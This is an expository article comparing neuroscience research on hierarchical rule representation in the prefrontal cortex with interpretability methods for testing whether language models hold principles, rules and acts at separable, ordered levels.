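# Do Neural Networks Represent Behavioral Rules at Graded Levels of Abstraction?

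## What it would mean for a network to hold rules at several levels

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, carry out tasks and turn down some requests. They describe the behavior they want in ordinary language and at different levels of detail, from broad aims to flat prohibitions and sample answers. Training turns all of this into adjustments to the same billions of numbers, none of which is labeled. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the broad and narrow instructions end up as separate things inside the network, with the broad ones controlling the narrow ones.

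Neuroscientists asked this question about the brain before anyone asked it about language models. According to an influential theory, the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, represents broad goals, general rules and particular responses separately, and the broader levels control the narrower ones.

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model has access to staff files and refuses a user's request to pass on a colleague's medical record. The refusal is an act, one response in one situation. It may come from a rule, "do not share medical records", which ties a kind of situation to a kind of act and so covers every other medical record in the files. The rule may in turn come from a principle, respect for privacy, from which many other rules follow about home addresses, salaries and private messages.

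A network may also not hold rules at several levels. It could decline a request because its training contained hundreds of similar requests that ended in refusals. It could also hold the medical rule without a broader privacy principle, in which case it would withhold the medical record but reveal the home address. A model with two hundred narrow rules could even appear to hold a single principle if it were tested only on cases those rules cover.

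The difference matters when someone wants to change a rule. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) uses Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when its parts interact more strongly or quickly within groups than between them, so a local change does not immediately affect everything else. In such a network, an engineer could let the assistant show medical records to the company doctor without making it more likely to disclose home addresses. The paper treats levels as a plausible modeling hypothesis and a convenient idealization, and real networks may not have them.

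### Three meanings of "abstract"

Researchers call principles more abstract than rules, and rules more abstract than acts. Unfortunately they also use the word for two other things.

In the brain literature, abstraction usually means policy abstraction, the number of nested conditions a person must settle before a response is fixed. Badre (2024), in *What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?*, starts with the simplest case, pressing a certain key when a certain color appears. Adding a cue that determines whether the color rules apply makes the policy more abstract, because the cue selects a set of rules but leaves the response open. Vogelsang and D'Esposito (2018), in *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*, use the example of an office telephone. You answer it in your own office but not in a colleague's, unless that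 colleague is away and has told you to take messages. For the medical record, the conditions might be whose record it is, whether that person has consented, and whether the consent covers this recipient.

Format invariance is a different property, which a representation has when it stays the same across changes in wording, language or layout. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention a task in which a model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers. The comparison is the same whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Likewise, a format-invariant representation of the medical rule would be the same whether the request came in English, in French or as a line in a spreadsheet.

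The remaining sense is generality of content, which ranks principles above rules and rules above acts. *BACH-V* (2026) uses the word in this sense and examines whether a model keeps abstract values distinct from one another, recognizes them in descriptions of concrete events, and applies them when choosing between concrete options. A model might do the first two but not the third. For example, it might recognize a breach of privacy in a description but still choose an option that breaches someone's privacy.

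These properties can vary independently. A hospital's disclosure procedure may nest six conditions but apply to a single form, which makes it high in policy abstraction and very low in generality. "Respect privacy" has no nested conditions but covers thousands of cases. A model may represent one patient's name identically in English and Arabic, which is format invariance without generality. It may also have a general representation of privacy for English prose and an unrelated one for computer code, which is generality without format invariance. So finding that later layers track more deeply nested conditions is not evidence that the network contains principles, and a representation that stays the same across languages need not be at a higher level than any other.

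The literature sometimes mixes these senses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "transit infrastructure" feature that responds to descriptions or images of trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognizable property. This one shows format invariance because it responds to both text and images, and generality because it covers both trains and ferries. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) cites theories of cognitive control to motivate its three levels, but those levels differ in how tightly a desired behavior is specified, which is closer to generality than to nesting. Even within neuroscience, *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex* (2021) distinguishes abstraction over time, over states and over policies.

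### Separation, ordering and top-down influence

Badre splits the claim that the lateral prefrontal cortex is a hierarchy into two claims. The first is that regions differ in function along an axis, and the second is that higher regions influence lower ones more than the reverse. Both can be tested in networks, but only after testing whether the levels are distinct, because they cannot be ordered otherwise.

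The levels are separate only if a researcher can read out and alter each one without disturbing the others. Suppose a researcher removes the office assistant's rule against sharing medical records. If the assistant then hands over the record but still withholds home addresses, the rule was separable from the privacy principle. If it reveals the addresses too, the model fails the test. The model also fails if every edit that weakens "respect privacy" is the same edit that weakens "do not share medical records".

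Ordering requires at least three levels that appear in a regular sequence across brain regions or network layers. Two are too few because any two things in different places form a sequence. A network fails this test if the principle, rule and act all become readable at the same depth, or if their order changes between topics. For example, privacy might become readable in an earlier layer than the medical rule, but honesty in a later layer than the rule against false invoices.

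Top-down influence means that a general principle affects specific acts more than those acts affect the principle. Weakening an assistant's respect for privacy should change how it handles medical records, while forcing it to release one particular record should leave its other behavior mostly unchanged. If the effects are equal in both directions, or larger from act to principle, the influence is not top-down. The two changes must also be comparable in size, which is hard to establish because there is no common unit for measuring a change to a principle and a change to an act.

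A system can pass one test and not another. For example, *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (Nee and D'Esposito, 2016) found that in the human prefrontal cortex, abstraction rises toward the front, while connections are most asymmetric in the middle.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each list in turn. The list as it stands at a given layer is an activation, and the running version that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. One layer does this:

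new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block processes each token position separately, and attention heads move information between positions. At the end of the user's request, a head scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, then brings over a processed version of the information at the high-scoring ones. This is how the words "medical record", or a line at the top of the conversation that forbids disclosure, can affect the position where the reply begins. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

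Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that a single residual stream probably carries more properties at once than it has numbers. One number is therefore unlikely to stand for privacy, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers.

The layered design also complicates the test of top-down influence. Within a single pass through the network, early layers affect late ones but not the reverse. Late layers can influence early ones only over the course of a reply, because the words the model has already written are fed back in as input. If the principle is readable at layer 10 and the act at layer 20, then within one pass changing the principle can alter the act, but changing the act cannot alter the principle. The architecture produces this asymmetry regardless of what the network has learned, so a fair test has to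 compare the levels at the same depth, or apply each change across many different requests and measure how far its effects spread.

### Probes, steering and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. To build one for privacy, a researcher collects activations from requests that threaten somebody's privacy and from requests that do not. A fitting procedure then looks for weights *w* and an offset *b* such that

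*w* · *h* + *b* > 0

when the activation *h* comes from a threatening request, and the sum falls below zero otherwise. If the probe goes on to sort new requests correctly, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe succeeds on information that has no effect on the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections. The enlarged model behaves exactly like the original, yet a probe could read gender off the new neuron perfectly. In the office example, a "privacy"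 probe may be detecting little more than the word "medical". A failed probe is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because the network might store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Steering changes the activation and watches the behavior:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is a direction, often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set, and α sets the steering strength. If adding a privacy direction makes the assistant refuse requests it would otherwise grant, and subtracting it makes the assistant hand over the record, then the direction is sufficient to change the behavior. But it may play no part in the assistant's refusals without steering.

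Steering a network hard enough also puts it into states that no text would produce. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers models between following a system instruction and following a user who wants something else. In one example, the unsteered model gives the user the structured data format they asked for, and steering toward the user works as intended, producing an even more elaborate version of that format. In another, steering too strongly makes the model produce a string of bleak negations ("you have long since stopped...") instead of an answer. If the researchers had counted only how often the output satisfied the instruction, they could have mistaken some of this damage for control. Muratore and Mathis also cite several studies in which the directions that read a concept differ from those that change it, so a researcher can't simply reuse a probe's weights as the steering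 direction.

Activation patching uses activations copied from another run of the network rather than constructed ones. Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain it with a network that adds three numbers, so it outputs 6 for 1, 2 and 3. The hypothesis is that a certain location holds the sum of the first two numbers. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activation at that location, and pastes it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. The output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right, but 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the location holds only the first number.

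For the assistant, one run would contain the request for the medical record and the other a request for the colleague's job title. If copying an activation from the job-title run into the medical-record run makes the assistant release the record, that activation affects the decision, but it need not contain the rule. Near the last layer, the copied activation may encode little more than the opening words of a compliant answer. In that case, the patch changes the assistant's behavior but provides no evidence about rules at more abstract levels.

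Copying a whole activation also copies everything else in it. Researchers therefore often replace only a part, which Muratore and Mathis write as

*h*(new) = π*h*(source) + (*I* − π)*h*(base)

where π picks out a few directions to take from the source run and *I* − π keeps the rest of the base run. This is more precise, at a price. The mixture is once again an activation that the network might never reach by itself.

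### When a description fits a network

Probes, steering and patching each test a particular place in the network. Causal abstraction turns such tests into a claim about how the whole network works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a common theory that covers patching, steering and most of the field's other methods. The researcher writes a simple high-level description and maps its parts to the network's activations. For the assistant, the description could be a diagram in which the principle sets the rule and the rule sets the act. The description fits if interventions on the diagram and the corresponding interventions on the network have the same result. For example, if switching off the principle in the diagram makes the assistant send the record, the corresponding change in the network should do so too. The usual score is the share of interventions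 on which the two give the same output.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping between an algorithm and a network can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes a few further conditions, including that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. They also showed that the problem arises in practice, using the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. With flexible mappings, a sensible algorithm for this task perfectly fitted language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task at all. Similarly, a flexible enough mapping might "find" principle, rule and act in an assistant that has learned nothing.

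However, the agreement under these mappings collapsed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the sentences used for fitting. Geiger and colleagues build on this point in their 2025 reply. They accept the proof and agree that a contorted mapping still counts as an implementation in a minimal sense, but argue that it lacks explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what the system will do on untried inputs. They also adopt three criteria for saying that something inside a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can misrepresent the property. An assistant that released a medical record because it mistook the record for a public document would meet the third criterion.

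Most researchers guard against the problem by allowing only linear mappings, which can do little more than rotate and stretch the space of activations. This helps less than they had hoped. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear mapping can combine two unrelated directions, one that sorts the inputs and one that changes the output, and so produce the appearance of a mechanism. They fitted a mapping to Pythia-1b, a small language model, in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. They fitted another to Llama 3.1 8B for the carried one in two-digit addition. Swapping the supposed carry between problems changed the tens digit much as the textbook method predicts. Yet the model was evidently adding by other means, because it still solved 98.8 percent of the problems after they deleted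 the directions involved, compared with 99.1 percent before.

This result complicates the search for rules at several levels. A model that can discuss privacy very likely has a direction that separates private matters from public ones, and a model that refuses requests very likely has one that pushes toward refusal. Combining the two produces what looks exactly like a principle governing an act, even if the directions are unrelated in normal use. One check is to delete the supposed principle and see whether the refusals stop. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so continued refusals are strong evidence against the principle but don't quite rule it out.

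## How the prefrontal cortex is thought to rank rules

Neuroscientists give people tasks with more and more nested conditions and measure which parts of the frontal lobe respond. Most of this work concerns the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the lobe. The premotor cortex, which prepares movements, lies behind it, and the frontal pole is at its front end. The hierarchical view originally held that regions farther forward deal with more abstract conditions and direct the regions behind them.

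Etienne Koechlin and colleagues proposed an early version, the cascade model, in 2003. It has three kinds of control. In sensory control, the person presses a particular button for each color. In contextual control, the color indicates which task to perform, and the task determines the button. In episodic control, the meaning of the colors changes from one stretch of trials to the next, so the person also has to remember which stretch they are in. As Vogelsang and D'Esposito describe it, the model assigns sensory control to the premotor cortex, contextual control to an area in front of it, and episodic control to an area even farther forward.

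Koechlin's team also estimated how these areas affected one another by fitting a model of possible influences to the brain scans. During the episodic task, the front area influenced the middle one, and during the contextual task, the middle area influenced the premotor cortex. The sensory task produced no such influence. A cascade would produce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the team inferred the influences from brain activity without interfering with any of the areas.

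### Four tasks with colored squares

The cascade model ties abstraction to time, since its higher levels use information from longer ago. David Badre and Mark D'Esposito (2007) instead measured abstraction by counting nested conditions. Their volunteers performed four tasks in a scanner.

In the response task, the volunteer sees a colored square and presses a button determined by the color alone. For example, red might call for the index finger and blue for the middle finger (Brown University press release, 2009). In the feature task, the square contains an object, and the volunteer gives a positive or negative answer about one of the object's features, such as its orientation. The right answer depends on both the color and that feature.

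In the dimension task, volunteers see two objects and a colored square. A blue square means they should compare the objects' shapes, and an orange square means they should compare the textures. They then press a button to report whether the objects are the same or different in that respect. The context task looks the same on the screen, but the meanings of the colors change between blocks of trials. A yellow square might mean "compare shapes" in block 1 and "compare orientations" in block 2, so volunteers have to remember which block they are in.

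| Task | What the volunteer must settle, in order | Nested conditions | Region whose activity tracked the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | color | 1 | premotor cortex |
| Feature | color, feature | 2 | pre-premotor cortex, just in front of it |
| Dimension | color, dimension, match | 3 | inferior frontal sulcus, about midway |
| Context | block, color, dimension, match | 4 | frontal pole |

A task with four conditions is usually harder than a task with one, so the front of the brain might have been responding only to difficulty. To test this, Badre and D'Esposito gave each task three degrees of competition between the possible choices. In theory, the lowest degree in one task matched the middle degree in the task below it, which let them vary difficulty and abstraction separately.

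People's behavior also suggests that they treat such tasks as nested. Badre reviews experiments in which switching a higher-order rule slowed people down more than switching a lower-order one. People also learn sets of rules faster when the rules are nested, and they impose a nested structure even when doing so takes effort and brings no immediate advantage.

### What damage at one level does to the others

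A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. Badre and colleagues therefore gave the four tasks to 12 patients with frontal lobe damage in *Hierarchical cognitive control deficits following damage to the human frontal lobe* (2009). They reasoned that if the front regions work through the regions behind them, damage farther back should also impair the more abstract tasks, even when the front regions are intact. For example, damage to the pre-premotor cortex should impair both the feature task and the dimension task, while damage to the inferior frontal sulcus should impair the dimension task but not the feature task.

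The patients' results followed this pattern. The probability that a patient showed a deficit was 62 percent across all the tasks. It rose to 91 percent when the patient had a deficit at a lower level and to 76 percent when the patient had one at a higher level. Vogelsang and D'Esposito call the change to 76 percent weak.

These percentages could also arise if the higher-level tasks were simply harder. Mildly injured patients would then fail only the hardest tasks and badly injured patients would fail them all, wherever the injury was. A low-level deficit would therefore predict a high-level one better than the reverse. The stronger evidence is that injuries farther forward affected the more abstract tasks.

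In a larger study, Azuar and colleagues (2014) gave Koechlin's tasks to 26 patients. Those with premotor damage did worse than healthy people at all three levels. Damage in the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired performance at the middle and highest levels, and damage at the front impaired it only at the highest. However, *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control* (2017) points out that the episodic task contains the sensory one. A patient who can no longer match colors to buttons will fail at both, even if the brain has no hierarchy. Similarly, an office assistant that can't recognize a medical record will fail to follow every rule about medical records, but that failure doesn't show how its rules depend on one another.

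In their 2017 study, Nee and D'Esposito used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt one region at a time in healthy volunteers. Disrupting the back of the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired the lowest level of control, disrupting the middle impaired the next level, and disrupting the front impaired the highest. This is closer to the test of separation than the patient studies are, because each disruption was temporary, and the higher and lower levels could each be impaired without the other.

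### Gates between the cortex and the basal ganglia

None of these experiments explains how a higher level could control a lower one. One proposal starts from how the brain selects movements. The premotor cortex holds several candidate movements, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, release one and hold back the rest. Frank and Badre (2011), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, built a computer model in which the same kind of gate operates on working memory. An input gate determines what a region of cortex stores, and an output gate determines which stored items can affect the response. The model is hierarchical because the items stored in a region farther forward help set the output gate of the region behind it.

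Frank and Badre used a task from an earlier brain-scanning experiment. Its 18 stimuli combine three shapes, three orientations and two colors, and the learner must respond to each by pressing one of three buttons. In the "flat" version, the learner must memorize all 18 pairings. In the hierarchical version, only shape matters when the color is red, and only orientation matters when it is blue. The learner then needs only six pairings, three for shapes and three for orientations, plus one rule about which set to use.

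On a trial of the hierarchical version, the region farther back stores both the shape and the orientation, while the region in front stores the color. The color determines which of the two the output gate releases to the motor circuit. One color makes the gate release the shape and hold back the orientation, and the other does the reverse. The motor circuit then selects the button for the item it receives, so the higher level affects the choice only through the gate.

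The model learns from reward when to open each gate. When an outcome is better than expected, a burst of simulated dopamine strengthens the units that opened the gate, and when it is worse, a dip strengthens the units that keep the gate closed. The network has to learn to store color in the front region and shape and orientation in the region behind it. But Frank and Badre built in the connection from the front region to the gates behind it so that the network could learn nested rules. Networks with this connection did better on hierarchical tasks than networks without it, which shows that the connection is useful but not that the brain has it.

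They also wanted to infer from a person's choices whether that person was looking for nested rules. For this they used a second, simpler model:

*P*(button) = *w* · *P*(button | nested rules) + (1 − *w*) · *P*(button | flat rules)

The weight *w* rises as predictions from nested rules earn more reward than predictions from flat ones. When this formula was applied to the choices of simulated networks, the estimate of *w* correlated with how abstract a gating policy the network had learned. This could be checked directly by inspecting the network's connections, which is impossible with a human volunteer.

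Some evidence from real brains fits the proposal. In the scanning experiment, the premotor cortex and the area in front of it were both active early in learning, but activity in the front area faded if there was no nested rule to find. People with more early activity there were also more likely to discover the rule when there was one. The wiring looks suitable too. Vogelsang and D'Esposito describe a study in which front areas of the cortex connected to both the front and the back of the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, while areas farther back connected only to its back. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, found different electrical signatures on the scalp for storing an item, releasing it and making a movement. According to *The thalamus encodes and updates context representations during hierarchical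 cognitive control* (2024), the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia back to the cortex, also takes part. Badre nevertheless thinks the link between gating at several levels and interacting loops needs more evidence. In a transformer, attention heads are the obvious candidates for a similar job.

### A network that formed its own rules

Frank and Badre gave their network separate units for color, shape and orientation, and most earlier models of the prefrontal cortex also had hand-built rules. In *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control*, Rougier, Noelle and colleagues (2005) asked whether a network could form a rule such as "attend to shape" on its own.

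The network was trained on objects that varied in five dimensions (color, size, shape, position and texture), with four possible features in each. It learned four tasks: naming a feature, saying whether two objects matched, picking the smaller value and picking the larger. Only one dimension mattered at a time, and it stayed the same for 200 trials. The network had to discover from its mistakes when the relevant dimension had changed. A "prefrontal" layer of 30 units could maintain its activity from trial to trial, and a gate cleared that activity when an expected reward failed to arrive.

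By the end of training, each prefrontal unit responded to all the features of a single dimension. This happens because the same prefrontal units stay active while shape is the relevant dimension, even as the objects change from circle to triangle to square, so they form connections to all the shapes. A unit that also responds to colors causes errors, and the gate shuts it off after each error. This weakens the unit, leaving those that respond only to shape.

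Rougier and colleagues measured how closely a unit matched one dimension with

*d* = max |*w* · *t*ₖ| / Σ |*w* · *t*ₖ|

where *w* is the unit's set of connection strengths and *t*ₖ is a pattern that marks every feature of dimension *k*. The score is 1 for a unit that serves one dimension only, and 0.2 for one that serves all five equally. Networks with higher average scores coped better with new objects. The correlation was 0.97, although it covers only four combinations of network design and training.

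The full network had seen only 324 of the 1,024 possible objects in each task, but it answered correctly on about 85 percent of the rest. Networks without the full prefrontal machinery made roughly three times as many errors. Training the full network on two tasks instead of four, with the same total number of trials, had an even larger effect, increasing its errors on new objects more than fourfold. The network could use a separate set of representations for each task when there were only two, but this became inefficient with four.

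Simulated injuries also had effects like those of frontal damage in patients. After Rougier and colleagues removed 30 percent of the prefrontal units, the network became slower at naming the ink color of a word that spelled a different color. In a card-sorting test where the sorting rule changes without warning, larger injuries made the network keep using the old rule.

So ordinary learning can separate a rule from the acts it governs, provided the network can keep its representation of the rule stable and is trained on the rule in enough different tasks. But the experiment favored such rules because every task required attention to exactly one dimension. Rougier and colleagues doubt that such clean representations would help as much with face recognition, where categories are graded. The network also had only one level above the response, so the experiment can't show how rules at different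 levels are ordered.

### The dispute over the top of the hierarchy

Not all later experiments fit the simple progression from premotor cortex to frontal pole. In one task, people watch a stream of numbers and letters. The most recent number, 1 or 2, determines whether A or B is the relevant context letter, and that letter determines whether X or Y is the target. These conditions are nested, but in *The Function and Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Reynolds, O'Reilly and colleagues (2012) found no difference between front and back when they compared the levels. Other experiments with the same task did find differences, though not where earlier studies had predicted. Reynolds and colleagues attribute regional differences to the need to keep context in working memory. In a separate study, Crittenden and Duncan attribute the activity at the front to difficulty.

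Nee and D'Esposito designed their experiment in *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex* partly to answer the argument about difficulty. Volunteers followed the letters of the word "tablet", or the points of a star, and judged whether each item came next in the sequence. In one condition, they had to remember their place while ignoring distractors. This was the easiest condition, with the fastest and most accurate answers, yet it activated the frontmost areas. Those areas also responded similarly to letters and positions, unlike the areas behind them. In this experiment, both format invariance and the demands of control over time increased toward the front.

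The region at the top of the hierarchy should have the largest surplus of outgoing over incoming influence. In Nee and D'Esposito's data, that was the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex, not the frontal pole. Macaque anatomy fits this result, since Goulas and colleagues (2014) found that the ratio of outgoing to incoming connections was highest in the middle of the monkey prefrontal cortex. This middle region lies around the inferior frontal sulcus, where activity had tracked the dimension task, which has three nested conditions, whereas activity in the frontal pole had tracked the task with four.

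Vogelsang and D'Esposito reconcile the findings by distinguishing two hierarchies. The frontal pole may be at the top of a hierarchy of representation, because it deals with the most abstract information, while the middle region is at the top of a hierarchy of control. Badre's explanation is that the middle region joins two systems, receiving information about the outside world from behind it and plans, memories and expectations from in front. He also considers whether the front handles the future more than abstraction. In a 2021 study by Nee, activity toward the back correlated with how fast people responded on the current trial, and activity toward the front with how fast they responded on later ones.

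*Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a review by Chau, Law and colleagues (2025), reports that many patients with damage to the frontal pole do well on standard tests, including the card-sorting test. These patients don't seem to have lost their highest rules either. One, an architect, had average or better scores on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire. In another study, 18 patients did normally on a well-structured planning puzzle but poorly when they had to plan a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of time and money. A patient known as Z.P. memorized two sets of actions and could later recall both, but not which he was supposed to carry out. The frontal pole seems to matter most when a task has little structure or a person has to remember an intention until later, and many rule-following tasks don't require it. These injuries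 often extend into neighboring areas, so they don't establish what the lateral frontal pole does by itself.

Recordings from monkeys more directly challenge the idea that the hierarchy runs simply from back to front. *Reward-related choices determine information timing and flow across macaque lateral prefrontal cortex* (Tang, Bartolo and Averbeck, 2021) reports recordings from more than 6,000 neurons in two monkeys that chose between two pictures for a reward. In some blocks the reward depended on which picture the monkey chose, and in others on whether it looked left or right. No cue showed which kind of block it was, so the monkeys had to work out the rule from their rewards. The rule was more strongly represented toward the back, whereas in a simple back-to-front hierarchy it should have been clearest toward the front. The comparison with humans is imperfect, because macaques appear to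 lack a counterpart to the human lateral frontal pole.

### How the brain does on the three tests

The levels of control are partly separable in the brain. Magnetic pulses can impair one level at a time, and damage toward the front of the prefrontal cortex can leave performance on simpler tasks intact. But according to Badre, recordings in animals suggest that neurons throughout the lateral prefrontal cortex carry most kinds of information about a task, with gradual differences between regions. He leaves open how these populations represent general rules separately from particular combinations of stimulus and response. That question is more about the geometry of their activity than its location.

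The evidence for ordering is better. Badre cites an analysis of 14,371 brain-imaging studies by Abdallah and colleagues (2022), who examined which parts of the brain tend to be active together with each point in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Position from back to front accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in these patterns, twice as much as position from top to bottom. The types of task also changed from back to front, starting with eye movements and attention, then task switching and decision making, then empathy and memory. This is a regular sequence with more than two steps, but it does not rank tasks by number of nested conditions, and nobody has found a single property that explains all of it.

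Top-down influence also has reasonable support, if "top" means the region with the most control. Much of the human evidence comes from statistical models of brain scans, but some comes from intervention. In a small study of people with Parkinson's disease, electrical stimulation of the basal ganglia strengthened the asymmetry between front and back in early-stage patients. This fits the gating account, but the study did not link the change to behavior.

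It would therefore be unfair to fail a language model because its levels overlap or its most abstract representations are not the most influential, since the brain would fail the same test. The comparison is also limited because nearly all these experiments study policy abstraction, using rules about colors, shapes and buttons that people learned minutes earlier. They do not test whether the brain represents respect for privacy separately from the rule against passing on medical records.

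## Hidden rules in a reversal-learning task

Rougier and colleagues' network had to learn from its errors which dimension of an object mattered. Reversal-learning tasks require the same kind of learning in a simpler setting, and researchers have given closely related versions to monkeys, people, mice and language models.

On each trial, a learner sees one of four stimuli and answers left or right. Feedback soon shows which answer goes with which stimulus. For example, the nonsense words "baf" and "teq" might go with left, and "zir" and "dru" with right. Then all the mappings reverse without warning, and dozens of trials later they reverse back. Researchers call each set of mappings a context. The context is hidden because no single stimulus reveals it.

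Almost any learner will get the first trial after a switch wrong. A learner that represents the hidden context can conclude from that error that all four associations have reversed, and respond correctly when each of the other three stimuli first appears. A learner that stores the four associations separately will make one error on each stimulus. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on the first appearance of each remaining stimulus, and call above-chance performance on these trials inference. Guessing would give 50 percent correct, while a learner with separate associations would score close to zero.

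The rule "baf goes with left" specifies an act, pressing left. The context determines which set of rules applies, so it is one step higher than the rules in policy abstraction. The context is not a principle, because the mappings are arbitrary and cannot be derived from anything more general.

### Two measures of geometry

A classifier can decode the context from a brain or network even if the context has no single representation shared across stimuli, because the classifier can combine a separate distinction for each stimulus. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). Both treat the activity in each situation as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

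The first measure is cross-condition generalization performance. The researcher trains a linear classifier to tell the contexts apart in some conditions and tests it in conditions left out of training. The second is the parallelism score, which does not use a classifier. The researcher draws an arrow from each point in context 1 to a partner in context 2 and calculates how close the arrows are to parallel. The score is 1 for parallel arrows and 0 for arrows at right angles.

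Consider three neurons and two stimuli, with activity at these points:

| Stimulus | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

The plane *x* + *z* = ½ separates the contexts, since *x* + *z* is 0 at both points in context 1 and 1 at both points in context 2. But a classifier trained on A alone would place its boundary at *x* = ½, because A's two points differ only in *x*. Both of B's points have *x* = 0, so the classifier would assign both to context 1 and be right 50 percent of the time. Training on B and testing on A also gives 50 percent.

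The arrows for A, (1, 0, 0), and B, (0, 0, 1), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing of points and keep the highest score, because they do not assume that points for the same stimulus belong together. The other pairing gives a cosine of −½, so the parallelism score remains 0.

If B's point in context 2 moves to (1, 1, 0), the four points form a square. Both arrows are then (1, 0, 0), so the parallelism score is 1, and the classifier trained on A also classifies B perfectly. In a network with this geometry, a single shift along *x* would encode the switch for both stimuli.

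The two measures can also give different results. If B's points are at (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0), the four points form a slanted parallelogram. The arrows are still parallel, but the classifier trained on A assigns both of B's points to context 2, so its accuracy is again 50 percent.

The real experiments have eight conditions, four in each context. For cross-condition generalization, the classifier trains on three conditions from each context and is tested on the remaining two, and the researchers average over all 16 ways of doing this. The parallelism score is

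PS = max over pairings of (1/6) Σ *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ

where *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the four arrows, each scaled to length 1, and the sum covers the six possible pairs of arrows. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable "abstract" when it generalizes across conditions in this way. This is closest to format invariance, since the representation of the context stays the same while the stimulus changes.

### Monkeys, people and mice

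Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to four images by releasing or continuing to hold a button. The context switched after 50 to 70 trials. Performance fell below chance on the first image after a switch, but it was above chance on the other three even when they had not yet appeared in the new context.

The researchers recorded from 1,378 neurons across the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before an image appeared, classifiers for the context generalized across conditions in all three areas. After the image appeared, a classifier could still decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but generalization there fell to chance. This resembles the first set of points in the example. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that choosing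 a response requires the brain to mix the context with the image, which would disrupt the regular geometry.

Generalization was also lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and about 7 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding of the context fell by 5 to 7 points, but these estimates were about three times as uncertain, and the drops were not significant. The data therefore do not establish that the two measures differ in their relation to mistakes, or that the geometry matters for behavior while the mere presence of the information does not.

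Bernardi and colleagues also point out that inference does not require an abstract representation of context, since an animal could in theory use an enormous look-up table of possible trial sequences. But when they trained a simulated network on a version of the monkeys' task, its last layer developed the abstract geometry for the hidden context in a considerable fraction of runs, although neither the input nor the output contained that context explicitly.

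Hristos Courellis and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, in *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, reports that the team recorded more than 3,000 neurons. When people successfully inferred the switch, the regular geometry appeared in the hippocampus but not in the amygdala or the recorded frontal areas. People who learned the mappings from verbal instructions developed a similar geometry. Stefano Fusi, who worked on both studies, compares the task to flying from New York to London, where a traveler who knows both cities looks right before crossing the road, even in a part of Britain they have never visited.

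The human prefrontal cortex can form this geometry, even though it was missing from those frontal areas. In brain scans of 20 trained volunteers, the left lateral prefrontal cortex had an abstract representation of a spoken word that selected the rule by determining which of two pictures decided the answer. A classifier for the word generalized to new combinations of pictures with 60 percent accuracy, which is low but clearly above chance for scans of this region. In another task, the volunteers had to combine the word with both pictures, and classifiers generalized for the category of the answer but not for the word. The geometry therefore seems to depend on the structure of the task, at least after long practice.

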